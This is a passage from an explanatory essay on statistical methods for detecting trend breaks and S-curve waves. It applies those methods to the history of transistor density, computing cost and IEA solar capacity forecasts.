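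### Several breaks, and bends without jumps

A chain of S-curves alternates between fast and slow growth, so a test for one break may miss it. If growth is fast, then slow, then fast again, any single date splits the series into two periods that may have nearly the same average growth rate. The Bai-Perron method can detect several breaks at once. The analyst sets the maximum number of breaks and the minimum segment length, and the method returns the dates that minimise the total squared residuals.

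*Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (Bai and Perron, 2003) describes a fast way to search for breaks in a trend. There are 1.9 million ways to place five breaks in a fifty-year series, but only 1,275 possible segments. The algorithm combines the results for these segments instead of trying every arrangement.

To choose the number of breaks, Casini and Perron recommend starting with a "double maximum" test, which compares no breaks with any number up to a limit, usually five. If the test detects a break, the analyst checks whether adding one more improves the fit, then another. Casini and Perron advise against applying this second step mechanically because it can stop too early. Fixing the break dates one after another gives the right dates in many models if the series is long enough, but not for breaks in a linear trend.

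The method's usual settings suit long, clearly separated regimes. In the nine-year chain, each fast or slow phase lasts about four and a half years, so fifty years contain around eleven phases. With a minimum segment of 15%, or 7.5 years, the method cannot isolate a single phase and can place at most five breaks. Allowing shorter segments solves this problem, but averaging over only four or five noisy years produces many more false breaks.

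The standard version also allows the level to jump at each break. Estima, a maker of econometrics software, points out that the method cannot handle a trend that changes slope without a jump, which is the more natural picture of a maturing technology. Segmented regression covers this case by fitting

ln(y) = a + g × t + d × max(0, t - b)

where b is the date of the bend and d the change in the growth rate. A computer tries many values of b and keeps the best. S-curves bend gradually, however, so b marks the middle of a transition rather than an event, and it can shift when the analyst adds or removes a few years at either end.

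Forecasters often most want to know the growth rate after the last break. Elliott and Müller (2008), in *Pre and Post Break Parameter Inference*, show that treating the estimated break date as exact produces confidence intervals that miss the true value too often, unless the break is large. The standard error that software reports for recent growth is therefore usually too small.

### Splitting a series into logistic curves

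A multi-logistic or "loglet" decomposition models the chain as a sum of logistic curves, each with its own ceiling L, steepness k and inflection point t0. The analyst first looks for peaks in the growth rate, which suggest starting values for the inflection points, and for flat stretches, which suggest starting values for the ceilings. Software then adjusts all the parameters together to minimise the squared errors, usually on a log scale so that the latest and largest values do not dominate the fit.

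To check one wave, the analyst subtracts all the other fitted curves from the data and divides the remainder by that wave's ceiling to get F. If the wave is logistic, plotting ln(F/(1 - F)) against time should give a straight line. This logarithm is called the Fisher-Pry transform, and *Electricity in international comparison* recommends plotting the ratio inside it, F/(1 - F).

The subtraction can hide a young curve. If a new technology supplies 5% of the total and the total is off by 10%, the error is twice the technology's contribution. The remainder may even be negative, which leaves the transform undefined.

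The transform is also a weak check on the assumed ceiling until a curve has passed its midpoint. For the levels 10, 50 and 90, which are equally spaced in time, the correct ceiling of 100 gives two equal steps of 2.20, while a ceiling of 120 gives steps of 2.06 and 1.43, an obvious bend. For the three early measurements used before (2.500, 4.878 and 9.302), the correct ceiling gives two steps of 0.693 and a ceiling of 200 gives steps of 0.681 and 0.668, a difference too small to detect in real data.

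The number of fitted curves can differ from the number of technologies. Three logistic curves, one of them declining, can reproduce a single Gompertz curve almost perfectly. An analyst who fits only logistic curves may therefore use several to describe one technology whose growth fades more slowly than a logistic curve's.

*A Method to Select Between Gompertz and Logistic Trend Curves* (Franses, 1994) describes a test that doesn't require a known ceiling. Over time, the logarithm of the growth rate stays constant for a pure exponential, falls in a straight line for a Gompertz curve, and bends downwards for a logistic curve. Franses therefore regresses this logarithm on t and t² and checks whether the t² term is significant. For tractors in Spain, the term had a t statistic of -3.74, which favours the logistic curve. For cars in the Netherlands, it was 1.03, so the Gompertz curve was adequate.

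The test applies to one wave at a time, since growth picks up again when a successor arrives. It also needs positive growth every year, because a negative number has no logarithm. Franses suggests interpolating over the years without positive growth and adds that if there are many, both curves may be unsuitable.

### How much better must the fit be?

Each added logistic curve brings three more parameters, so the fit nearly always improves, whether or not the curve is real. Information criteria subtract a charge for this. For a model fitted by least squares to n observations, with p parameters including the error variance, the two most common are

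AICc = n × ln(RSS/n) + 2p + 2p(p + 1)/(n - p - 1)

BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + p × ln(n)

AICc is the Akaike information criterion corrected for small samples, and BIC is the Bayesian information criterion. The analyst calculates one of them for each model and prefers the model with the lowest value. Burg and Ausubel used AICc to compare exponentials with logistic waves for chip density. The table shows how much a sum of logistic curves must reduce the squared residuals to beat a single exponential on 40 yearly values.

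| Logistic curves | Parameters | Reduction needed under AICc | Reduction needed under BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6% | 9% |
| 2 | 7 | 24% | 31% |
| 3 | 10 | 41% | 48% |
| 4 | 13 | 57% | 60% |
| 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% |

BIC is stricter than AICc for models with a few curves, but AICc becomes stricter at six curves because its correction grows quickly when there are only about two observations per parameter.

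Both formulas assume independent errors, so they fail on a random walk, as the Chow test does. If an analyst cuts a random walk with drift into three equal pieces and fits a separate line to each, the squared residuals are on average about two thirds smaller than with a single line. With 40 values and the two break dates counted as parameters, a reduction of only 35% is enough for AICc to select the three lines, and 42% is enough for BIC. Both would usually select three trends when there is only one, even if the analyst hadn't searched for the best places to cut. Information criteria are useful for comparing models whose residuals look random, but much less so when the residuals of the simpler model still form runs.

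### Forecasting years that the fit has not seen

Analysts can test the models on held-out data without having to count parameters. With an expanding window, the analyst fits every model to, say, the first 20 years, forecasts the following years and records the errors, then adds one year and repeats until the data run out. *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses* distinguishes these growing samples from rolling ones, which keep a constant length by dropping the oldest observations. A rolling window adapts faster after a break but estimates the growth rate less precisely.

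Every step of the fit, including smoothing and choosing the number of curves, must use only data from the fitting window. If the analyst chooses six curves after seeing the whole record, the later years are no longer held out.

The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* required papers to test their forecasts on a hold-out sample, describe their technique clearly, and state their data and performance measure. Of the 327 papers that reached this stage, only 25 met all the requirements.

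An expanding-window test shows which model forecasts better, but that may not be the model with the right structure. In the nine-year chain, suppose an analyst forecasts from an inflection point, knowing the existing curves exactly but having no curve for the next technology. Two years ahead, the analyst's forecast is 4% too low, while an exponential with the chain's average growth rate is 5% too high. Nine years ahead, the analyst's forecast is 82% too low and the exponential is exactly right, so the exponential forecasts better at long range even though the series is a chain.

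The forecasts also overlap heavily. A 40-year record with a first window of 20 years gives twelve nine-year forecasts, but at most two of them share no years with each other, so twelve successes are not twelve independent pieces of evidence. The comparison should include a random walk with drift, which is often very hard to beat. Hamilton (2016), in *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, lists exchange rates, stock prices and inflation among the series where it has performed about as well as more elaborate models.

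### Waves that come from chance

A random walk with drift also produces convincing waves when a straight line is subtracted from it. Nelson and Kang (1981), in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series*, calculated that the remainder appears to follow a cycle about 0.83 times as long as the record. The apparent cycle would be roughly 41 years long in fifty years of data and 83 years long in a hundred years of data from the same process.

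Smoothing creates shorter and more regular waves. The Soviet statistician Eugen Slutsky demonstrated this with the last digits of numbers from a government lottery. *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes* (Slutzky, 1937) describes how he replaced each digit with the sum of ten consecutive ones. Neighbouring sums share nine digits and have a correlation of 0.9, so the new series rises and falls gradually. One stretch of it closely resembled an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877. *The Meaning of Slutsky* (Mahon and Davies, 2009) reports that the British statistician George Udny Yule independently found the same effect, now known as the Slutsky-Yule effect. In Prescott's *Slutsky Exercise*, economics students reproduce it with 160 coin flips.

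Smoothing growth rates can create waves that look like S-curves even when the underlying changes are random. Suppose yearly growth rates are independent and normally distributed, as in a random walk with drift. After two passes of a three-year moving average, peaks in growth are six years apart on average. After two passes of a five-year average, they are 7.9 years apart, and 50 yearly growth rates yield about five apparent waves. The width of the moving average determines the spacing of these apparent technology cycles.

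More refined filters have the same problem. Hamilton shows that the Hodrick-Prescott filter, which economists use to draw a smooth trend through a series, leaves a highly predictable cycle when applied to a random walk. The cycle's pattern depends only on the filter's smoothness setting. Hamilton proposes a replacement that compares each value with a forecast made two years earlier, but Moura (2022), in *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter: Comment*, shows that it also extracts a predictable cycle from a random walk.

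Waves that arise by chance can still be real rises and falls. A run of lucky years in a laboratory does speed up progress, and some economists read Slutsky's result as a hint that random events drive actual business cycles. But such a wave doesn't mean a technology has matured, and the end of one gives no reason to expect a successor.

The remedy is to find out how many waves the method detects when there is only one trend:

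1. Calculate the yearly growth rates of the real series and shuffle their order at random. Adding them up again gives a series with the same start, end and average growth, but no lasting fast or slow phases.
2. Repeat this at least 999 times. If the size of the measurement errors is known, simulate them separately, because shuffling breaks the link between an error in one year and its reversal in the next.
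3. Run the complete wave-finding method on every simulated series, with the same smoothing, the same rule for what counts as a wave and the same information criterion.
4. Count the waves in each. If c of the N simulated series contain at least as many as the real one, the p-value is (c + 1)/(N + 1).

Finding five waves in a fifty-year record is weak evidence of a chain if the method also finds five on average in shuffled data. The improvement in AICc, or the regularity of the gaps between waves, may distinguish a chain from chance better than the number of waves does, provided the analyst chooses which score to use before seeing the result.

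A small p-value shows that fast and slow years cluster more than chance would explain. Business cycles and changes in subsidies also produce clusters, so the result does not show that a succession of technologies is the cause. A large p-value is weak evidence for a single trend, because real handovers between technologies may not stand out from the simulations when the record is short and noisy.

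### How many years pass before a test notices?

Suppose a quantity has grown at an average rate of 0.40 per year for 30 years, and the rate then halves to 0.20. In each year, a lasting random shock with a standard deviation of 0.15 moves growth away from its average, as in a random walk with drift. After m years at the new rate, the difference between the average growth rates has a standard error of

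0.15 × square root of (1/m + 1/30)

If the date of the change in growth rate is known, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the change when the estimated difference between the old and new rates reaches 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of detection, the true difference must be 2.80 standard errors. The true difference here is 0.20, which gives m = 5.2, so the test requires six yearly observations after the change. If the date is unknown, the threshold rises to 2.95, the required difference to 3.79 standard errors, and the delay to 12 years. By then, a forecast that kept the old rate would be too high by a factor of e^(0.20 × 12), or about 11.

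| Standard deviation of yearly growth | Delay with a known date | Delay with an unknown date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3 years | 6 years |
| 0.15 | 6 years | 12 years |
| 0.20 | 11 years | 28 years |

The last column is approximate because its threshold comes from the theory for long series. In the first row, five years would be enough to distinguish the break from the noise, but a test that excludes break dates in the last 15% of the record cannot include this one until the sixth year.

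Monthly data would hardly shorten these delays. In a random walk with drift, the estimated growth rate depends only on the first value, the last value and the time between them, so points in between do not improve the estimate. If the noise is instead independent measurement error, more points do help, but the delay is much shorter even without them, because the shortfall from the old trend grows every year while the errors do not. A test for a bend at a known date then needs two years to detect the halving with 80% probability if the errors around a fixed trend are 10%, and four years if they are 25%.

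A slowdown within a chain may end before the test can detect it. In the nine-year example, growth stays below its average for about four and a half years at a time, but with a standard deviation of 0.15 the test needs six years, even when the date of the slowdown is known. An analyst could also repeat the test every year and stop at the first positive result, but this is another search, so it needs a higher threshold, which lengthens the delay further.

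### Past breaks and the next one

Casini and Perron review only methods that look for breaks in a completed sample. These methods can use data from both sides of a date, but a forecaster at the end of the record has data from only one side. Hamilton illustrates the difference with American stock prices. When the Hodrick-Prescott filter is applied to data up to 2016, the trend is nearly flat through the 2000s and the crash of 2008 appears as a temporary dip. When the filter is applied only to the data available in early 2009, much of the fall appears permanent.

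A fitted break model also does not forecast the next break. Extending it assumes that the latest growth rate continues forever. An analyst could add an assumption about how often breaks occur, but even a long record contains few of them. Suppose a series had five breaks in 45 years and breaks are equally likely in every year. The best estimate is one every nine years, but the 95% confidence interval runs from one every 4 years to one every 28. The probability of a break in the next five years could therefore be anywhere from 16% to 73%, and an analyst cannot tell from the count whether growth would then rise or fall.

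## What does the history of computing show?

Computer chips have one of the best-documented records of any technology, but researchers disagree about its shape, partly because they measure different things. Gordon Moore counted the components on a chip, which increase both when components shrink and when chips get bigger. Burg and Ausubel separated the two effects. In their data, transistors per chip doubled every 14 months at first and every 25 months later, while chip area doubled every 8.3 years. Density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, reflects miniaturisation alone, and it doubled every 33 months in the later period. The growth rates for density (0.252 per year) and area (0.084 per year) add up to 0.336 per year, which gives the doubling time of about 25 months for transistors per chip.

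### Six waves in chip density

Burg and Ausubel used the densest chip for each year from 1959 to 2013, made at first by Fairchild Semiconductor, where Moore worked in 1965, and later by Intel. They fitted three models to the logarithm of density and compared them by AICc, where lower values are better.

| Model | Main parameters | AICc |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential with one break | Doubling time of 17 months until 1972 and 33 months from 1973 | -26 |
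| Two logistic curves | Inflection points in 1979 and 2008, each curve taking 9.5 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling | -40 |
| Six logistic curves | Inflection points in 1966, 1972, 1980, 1991, 1999 and 2008, with an average of six years from 10% to 90% | -46 |

The exponential model left strongly autocorrelated residuals, and all the data after 1999 lay well above it. In the six-curve model, the ceilings rise from 18 transistors per square millimetre to about 9 million. (The published table gives the logarithm of the last ceiling as 9.95, but its confidence interval of 6.9 to 7.0 shows this is a misprint for 6.95.) According to Burg and Ausubel, density regularly rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly grew for at least three. By their account, rapid miniaturisation took up only two thirds of the transistor's history.

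### Do the waves hold up?

Six logistic curves have 18 parameters, or 19 with the error variance, and the record contains at most 55 yearly values. The six curves still have the better AICc after its penalty for those parameters, but the penalty does not account for the search that preceded the fit. An algorithm first looked for growth above 0.35 per year followed by several years in which density barely rose, so the flat years were partly a condition for counting something as a wave. Burg and Ausubel also smoothed their data to find the inflection points. Smoothing can itself create waves, and they did not check how many waves the same procedure finds in a random walk with drift.

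The published scores are hard to verify. The reported root-mean-square error falls from 0.034 with two curves to 0.008 with six. With 55 data points, the standard formula implies that this drop would lower AICc by more than 100, but the reported AICc falls by only 6.

The fitted curves don't reproduce the flat years either. With the published parameters, the sum of the six curves comes close to zero growth only once, in the mid-1980s, when the growth rate falls to about 0.07 per year. At the other four transitions between curves, the rate stays at about 0.2 or above, so density was still doubling every three and a half years or faster.

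On average, the waves and the exponential grow at nearly the same speed. The waves' tenfold rise every nine years is a doubling time of 32.5 months, compared with 33 months for the fitted exponential after 1973. Over the longer period from 1966 to 2008, the average doubling time is 27 months based on the waves' ceilings and 29 months based on the exponential with its one break. Someone who only wants the long-run trend gains almost nothing from the extra 13 or so parameters.

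At least part of the fifth wave, which has its inflection point in 1999, may also have a simpler cause. Intel began to put more and more memory on its processors in the 1990s, and Tuomi points out in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that memory circuits hold transistors much more densely than the rest of a processor. A version of Intel's Celeron processor from June 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, and one released a few months later had 19 million, because Intel had moved the fast memory onto the same piece of silicon. In the preceding Pentium generations, transistor counts had doubled only about every 54 months.

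A measure that does not depend on such choices looks smoother. The blog post *Moore's Law, past and future* tracks the smallest area a transistor can occupy in each generation of manufacturing process since 1994. By this measure, density doubled every 2.2 years until 2002 and slightly more slowly until 2009. In 2012 the industry switched to a new technology, replacing flat transistors with upright ones called finFETs, which kept the trend going for about another decade without a long plateau.

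Burg and Ausubel link their waves to inventions such as silicon gates and deep-ultraviolet lithography, which prints circuit patterns with short-wavelength light. They qualify most of these links with "perhaps", and some of the dates fit poorly. For example, they link the fifth wave to the 80486 processor, which came out ten years before the wave's inflection point.

The opposite reading is that the trend is a single exponential and the waves are noise. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* argues that S-curves can describe short stretches of such a trend but not longer ones, and cites a study of lithography equipment in which an apparent flattening did not last. The chip record does not settle which reading is right. Density has clearly grown faster in some periods than in others, and growth since the early 1970s has been slower than before, but the evidence for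 six separate technologies, each with its own ceiling, is much weaker.

### Was another pulse due?

In 2021, Burg and Ausubel concluded that "the next growth impulse in transistor miniaturization is due". They also made what they called a speculative leap by drawing a logistic curve through the inflection points of the six waves, and inferred that transistor density might saturate after one or possibly two more pulses.

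Intel stopped publishing the necessary data in 2014, but Apple's phone chips allow a rough test. The density of Apple's 2013 chip was close to the ceiling of Burg and Ausubel's sixth wave. The table compares later chips with an exponential forecast that starts at that chip's density and doubles every 33 months. All densities are in millions of transistors per square millimetre.

| Year | Apple chip | Actual density | Straight-line forecast |
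|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | A7 | 10 | 10 |
| 2017 | A11 | 48 | 27 |
| 2020 | A14 | 134 | 57 |
| 2023 | A17 Pro | 183 | 122 |

A pulse did come, with density rising almost fourteenfold in seven years, a doubling time of 22 months. But most of this growth had already happened when Burg and Ausubel wrote that a pulse was due. They had seen only unofficial estimates for Intel's newer chips, which showed no significant change. As eeNews Europe's *How long has the semiconductor industry got?* points out, Intel's progress had stalled while the manufacturers TSMC and Samsung continued to advance. The flat end of the record came from Intel alone, so it was a poor guide to the envelope for the whole industry. The article also notes that one of the paper's examples of a new wave, an AI chip from the startup Cerebras, is an increase in chip size, not density.

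Growth then slowed sharply. Between 2020 and 2023, Apple's density rose by a little over a third, a doubling time of almost seven years. TSMC, which makes these chips, says its 2-nanometre process is about 15% denser than its 3-nanometre process. (These names no longer refer to any physical dimension of the chip.) A 15% gain would bring Apple's density to around 210 million, compared with 260 million on the straight line for 2026. *Moore's Law, past and future* also finds a marked levelling off at the 2-nanometre generation.

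Wang (2026) reports in *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm* that customers had finalised four times as many designs for the 2nm process as for the 3nm process at the same stage, so weak demand is not the obvious cause.

The forecast of a new pulse was therefore right about the direction but put the pulse too late. It beat the assumption that density had reached its final ceiling in 2013, which would have been too low by a factor of 19 in 2023. It is harder to say whether the forecast beat the exponential, which was too low by a factor of 2.4 in 2020, because the recent slowdown has brought actual densities back towards the exponential.

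The second forecast is still open. If each pulse is roughly tenfold, one more after 2013 would end near 100 million transistors per square millimetre and two would end near a billion. The industry has passed the first level and slowed soon afterwards, as one would expect if one pulse had just ended. *Moore's Law, past and future* summarises a 2023 international industry roadmap that projects a further doubling around 2031 from stacking pairs of transistors on top of each other, and after that no more shrinking, only more layers of circuits. Getting from 210 million to a billion would take that doubling and another factor of 2.4 from the layers. It would also be unclear whether transistors stacked above the same square millimetre still belong to the same density series.

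### Faster than exponential over a century

Over a longer period, computing seems to speed up instead. Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy, in constant dollars, for 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century. He distinguished five successive technologies, or "paradigms": electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, individual transistors and integrated circuits, the only one that Moore's law describes.

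The line through all five computing technologies bends upwards on a logarithmic chart. Kurzweil puts the doubling time at three years from 1910 to 1950, two years from 1950 to 1966, and one year around 2000. He attributes the acceleration to feedback, in which better computers help engineers design the next ones and growing revenues pay for more research.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested such an acceleration with more careful statistics. They used six series on data storage, data transmission and computing speed, three of them measured per dollar. Five go back to the nineteenth century. Each series contains only record-breaking values, so it follows the envelope across technologies as different as punch cards and optical disks. They fitted the trend

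ln(y) = (1/λ) × ln(1 + λ(α + βt))

where α and β set the starting level and pace, and λ determines the shape. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year, 0.693 × |λ| years, until it reaches zero on a date when the formula predicts infinite performance.

The estimate of λ was significantly below zero in all six series, so Nagy and colleagues rejected exponential growth for each. They could not reject growth with shrinking doubling times. They allowed errors to persist from one year to the next, which makes this result more robust than one from an ordinary regression, but they still assumed that the errors eventually fade, unlike the shocks in a random walk.

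Two exponentials joined at a bend fitted slightly better than the formula in five of the six series, but the differences were too small to show which kind of acceleration was right. Nagy and colleagues did not treat the bends as technological revolutions, and they warned that a good fit to past data may not predict the future. The formula's date for infinite performance was too uncertain to be useful, and infinite performance is physically impossible.

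Computing speed could accelerate even while chip density grew more slowly than in the 1960s. Density measures one way of improving one kind of computer, whereas a computer's speed depends on density, clock speed (the number of basic steps a processor takes per second) and design, whose growth rates add. In Tuomi's figures for desktop computers, clock speed rose somewhat less than tenfold between 1986 and 1995, a growth rate of up to 0.26 per year. With density growing at 0.25, the combined rate could reach 0.51, a doubling time of 16 months.

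The period a study covers also matters. Burg and Ausubel start in 1959 and find that the doubling time of density lengthened from 17 to 33 months. A record that starts in the nineteenth century includes decades of mechanical calculators, so the electronic era looks like an acceleration even if growth within that era is steady or slowing. The six series that Nagy and colleagues used come from a collection published in 2006, too early to show much of the slowdown in processor speed that began around then.

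A chain of S-curves can also produce an accelerating envelope if the gaps between the curves shrink or their steps grow. Rejecting a single exponential therefore neither counts against Kurzweil's succession of paradigms nor confirms the individual S-curves.

### Tuomi's objection

Tuomi argues that Moore's law was never an accurate description and that people have changed its meaning to suit the data. In 1965 Moore wrote about the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component and expected it to double every year. In 1975 he switched to the most complex chips and predicted a doubling every two years. Others later shortened this to 18 months, then applied the same figure to processing power and finally to the price of computing. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971. Doubling that number every 18 months would give about 1.4 billion more transistors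 by 2000 than the 42 million in the Pentium 4.

Growth was also irregular. The number of transistors in Intel's processors doubled roughly every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386, and every 54 months in the early Pentium generations, before growth picked up again. The date assigned to a chip is also debatable, and moving points by several years can make an uneven trend look straight. A 16-kilobit memory chip was on sale in 1976, but judging by sales, it may not have reached its lowest production cost until about 1983.

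Kurzweil's essay has an answer to this kind of objection. He thinks the number of transistors is too narrow a measure and prefers computing speed per dollar, which also captures improvements in computer design. By that measure, the acceleration he describes would continue even if Moore's law had failed, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 anyway.

This answer is only partly convincing. Measuring what users get for their money is reasonable, and Tuomi's own figures imply an average doubling time of 24.5 months from 1971 to 2000, very close to Moore's 1975 prediction. But choosing a new measure when the old one slows makes the claim hard to refute, so a forecaster has to fix the measure before looking at the outcome. *It's Time to Redefine Moore's Law Again* (2017) even says that Moore's law cannot end because its definition changes as the industry does.

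Tuomi also disputes the popular idea that Moore's law drove the industry by giving companies a target. As Mollick (2006) describes that idea, firms base production goals on the law's predictions, and meeting the goals then strengthens belief in the law. To the extent that companies did this, they would have pushed harder after a slow year and saved some improvements for later after a fast one. The trend would then be smoother than progress in the technologies behind it, and would stay smooth only as long as companies could afford to meet the target.

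### Does only one order of magnitude remain?

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, objects to Kurzweil on different grounds, arguing that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long and that every such trend is the early part of an S-curve. When a logistic curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the corresponding exponential is 15% higher than the logistic. Modis considers the two clearly distinguishable at this point, where the ceiling is less than eight times the current level. From this and a few historical cases, he concludes that only about one order of magnitude of growth remains once a trend has begun to bend.

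Modis applied this to the number of transistors per microprocessor. Moore expected about three more doublings, so Modis assumed the count would grow less than eightfold and fitted an S-curve constrained to level off by the late 2020s. His latest data point was Intel's Poulson processor, due in 2012, which had 3.1 billion transistors, so his limit was about 25 billion. Apple's M3 Max of 2023 has 92 billion on one piece of silicon, although it includes graphics circuits that Poulson lacked. The limit was too low by a factor of almost four, and transistor counts are still growing.

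The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if the curve is logistic and has already visibly bent. Here, the assumption that growth was about to end came from Moore's expectation of three more doublings and from the required ceiling date, so the fit could not be independent evidence for it.

Forecasts of the end of Moore's law have repeatedly been pushed back, much like the S-curve fits that always place the slowdown near the present. *Moore on Moore* quotes the Intel engineer Mark Bohr's joke that the "end of Moore's Law is always 10 years away". The end could still come, though, and transistor density is growing much more slowly in the 2020s than it did in the 2010s.

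Modis disputes Kurzweil's account of successive technologies, arguing that a series of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve, in which the individual curves last longest near the middle and become shorter towards the end. He tried to use this pattern to estimate how close Microsoft Windows was to exhaustion from the time between versions. Burg and Ausubel's inflection points for chip density are 6, 8, 11, 8 and 9 years apart. The longest gap is in the middle, as Modis's theory predicts, but five gaps measured to the nearest year are too few to date the end of the larger S-curve.

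Some limit must exist, but that does not tell us when it will matter. Burg and Ausubel cite estimates that the fundamental physical limits of integrated circuits are many orders of magnitude beyond current technology, but they note that heat and cost may stop progress much earlier.

### How the choice of measure changes the answer

Whether Moore's law has ended depends on what is supposed to keep doubling. The table compares doubling times in earlier and more recent periods, but the figures are approximate because the products differ. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a package can contain several dies.

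| Measure | Earlier doubling time | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per die | 2.0 years (Intel processors, 1971-2000) | More than 4 years (Nvidia's largest AI dies, 2020-2024) |
| Transistors per package | 2.0 years (same Intel processors, one die each) | 2.1 years (AMD's AI accelerators, 2017-2025) |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 2.8 years (Fairchild and Intel, 1973-2013) | 6.7 years (Apple phone chips, 2020-2023) |
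| Clock speed | About 3 years (desktop computers, 1986-1995) | About 34 years (fastest desktop models, 2004-2024) |
| Speed of a single processor core | 1.7 years (1986-2003) | 10 years (2011-2018) |
| Calculations per dollar | About 1 year (Kurzweil's estimate for 2000) | 3.4 years (Nvidia graphics cards, 2010-2025) |

Clock speed is the clearest case of a curve that flattened. Until the mid-2000s, shrinking transistors made them faster and reduced the power each one used, so engineers could raise the clock speed without overheating the chip. This relationship, called Dennard scaling, ended when engineers could no longer lower the voltage in proportion to transistor size. Intel sold a 3.8-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2004, and AMD's fastest desktop processor of 2024 reaches 5.7 gigahertz, only 50% more.

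Growth in the speed of a single core, the part of a processor that runs one sequence of instructions, also slowed. According to Knowledge (XXG), an online encyclopedia, speed rose by 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, by 23% a year until 2011, and by 7% a year until 2018.

Transistor density kept rising after clock speed stalled, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several cores on a chip. Extra cores help only with tasks that can be split into parts that run at the same time. Training an AI model is such a task because it consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. For AI, the old trend therefore seemed to continue long after it had ended for many ordinary programs.

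The same kind of substitution is now keeping transistor counts on their old path. AMD's AI accelerators went from 12.5 billion transistors in 2017 to 185 billion in 2025, almost exactly the doubling every two years that Moore predicted in 1975. But the 2017 product was a single die, and the 2025 product combines many dies in one package. Lithography machines can print a die of at most about 850 square millimetres, and Nvidia's largest dies are already close to that size, so the number of transistors per die now grows little faster than density. A chart of transistors per product would therefore show an unbroken exponential despite a clear slowdown in transistors per die.

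Moore himself split the growth this way. As Tuomi recounts, Moore attributed a factor of about 20 between 1959 and 1975 to bigger chips, 32 to smaller components and 100 to cleverer design. He thought the gains from design were nearly exhausted and so predicted the slowdown, which he could not have foreseen from the total count alone.

Calculations per dollar are the closest measure to what Kurzweil wanted to track, and they have kept growing, but not at an accelerating rate. Nvidia's GTX 580 graphics card of 2010 could do 1.6 trillion calculations per second with 32-bit numbers and cost $499 at launch. The RTX 5080 of 2025 can do 56 trillion and cost $999. Calculations per dollar therefore rose 18-fold in 14 years, doubling every 3.4 years, or about every three years when prices are adjusted for inflation. Kurzweil's formula implies a doubling time of 11 months by 2025.

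That comparison is too pessimistic for AI, because many AI calculations can use much less precise numbers. With 4-bit numbers and a method that skips zeros, the RTX 5080 reaches 1,800 trillion calculations per second. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 20,000 trillion per second by about 2023, and he too assumed that simple neural-network operations would dominate by then. His forecast is 11 times what the card achieves, or about 6 times after adjusting for inflation since 2001.

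*Moore's Law, past and future* makes a similar point about Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train AI models. Smaller transistors account for only a fraction of its advantage over earlier chips, and much of the rest came from more efficient number formats and arithmetic. The gains from shorter number formats have an obvious limit, because going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit.

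## What does the history of energy show?

Energy forecasters have made large errors in both directions. For years they expected solar power to level off while it kept growing. A curve fitted to nuclear power in 1974 would have kept climbing long after construction slowed. Most energy records track the adoption of a technology, so total energy demand gives some outside evidence of where growth will level off, which the computing record in the previous section lacks.

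### The solar plateau that kept moving

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes long-term scenarios in its World Energy Outlook and shorter forecasts in its Renewables reports. Its 2009 outlook projected that solar capacity would grow from 23 gigawatts (GW) to 244 GW by 2030. Actual capacity passed 244 GW in 2016. The table shows this and later IEA forecasts as average additions per year.

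| IEA publication | Expected additions per year | Actual additions per year |
|---|---|---|
| World Energy Outlook 2009 | 11 GW (2010-2030) | 174 GW (2010-2025) |
| Renewables 2017 | 73 GW (2017-2022) | Roughly 130 to 150 GW (2017-2022) |
| Renewables 2022 | 250 GW (2022-2027) | 564 GW (2023-2025) |
| Renewables 2025 | 600 GW (2025-2030) | 634 GW (2025) |
| Renewables 2026 | 600 GW (2026-2031) | 547 GW (2026, estimate) |

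The last two forecasts, reported in pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) and Touriño Jacobo's *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (2026), each total 3,600 GW over six years. REN21's *Renewables 2025 Global Status Report* (2025) lists actual additions of 456 GW in 2023 and 602 GW in 2024, and IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) puts total capacity at around 2,800 GW at the end of 2025.

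These counts are inexact. For 2025 they range from 511 GW, in pv magazine Australia's *Global solar additions reached record 511 GW in 2025 says IRENA* (2026), to 664 GW, in pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). The IEA's figure was 605 GW in April, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), and 634 GW by November. For 2024, PV Tech's *World adds 553GW of solar capacity in 2024 as energy demand grows* gives a figure almost 50 GW below REN21's. The counts differ partly because some organisations measure the output of the panels and others measure the smaller output after conversion for the grid. These differences are too small to explain why the older forecasts were too low. Even the lowest count averages 482 GW a year for 2024 and 2025, nearly twice what the IEA expected in 2022.

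Hannam's *Reality keeps surprising the IEA* (2026) reports that a new book documents the agency's consistent underestimates. Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* explains that the agency's outlooks explore several possible futures. They were never meant as plain predictions, which is part of the explanation for the underestimates. One scenario in the 2025 outlook counts only policies already in force, and pv magazine reports that yearly solar additions in it stall at about their 2024 level. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* gives averages of 540 and 650 GW a year for the outlook's two scenarios. A scenario that leaves out future policies includes little that would raise installations further. In reality, solar became cheaper as production grew, and governments added new support.

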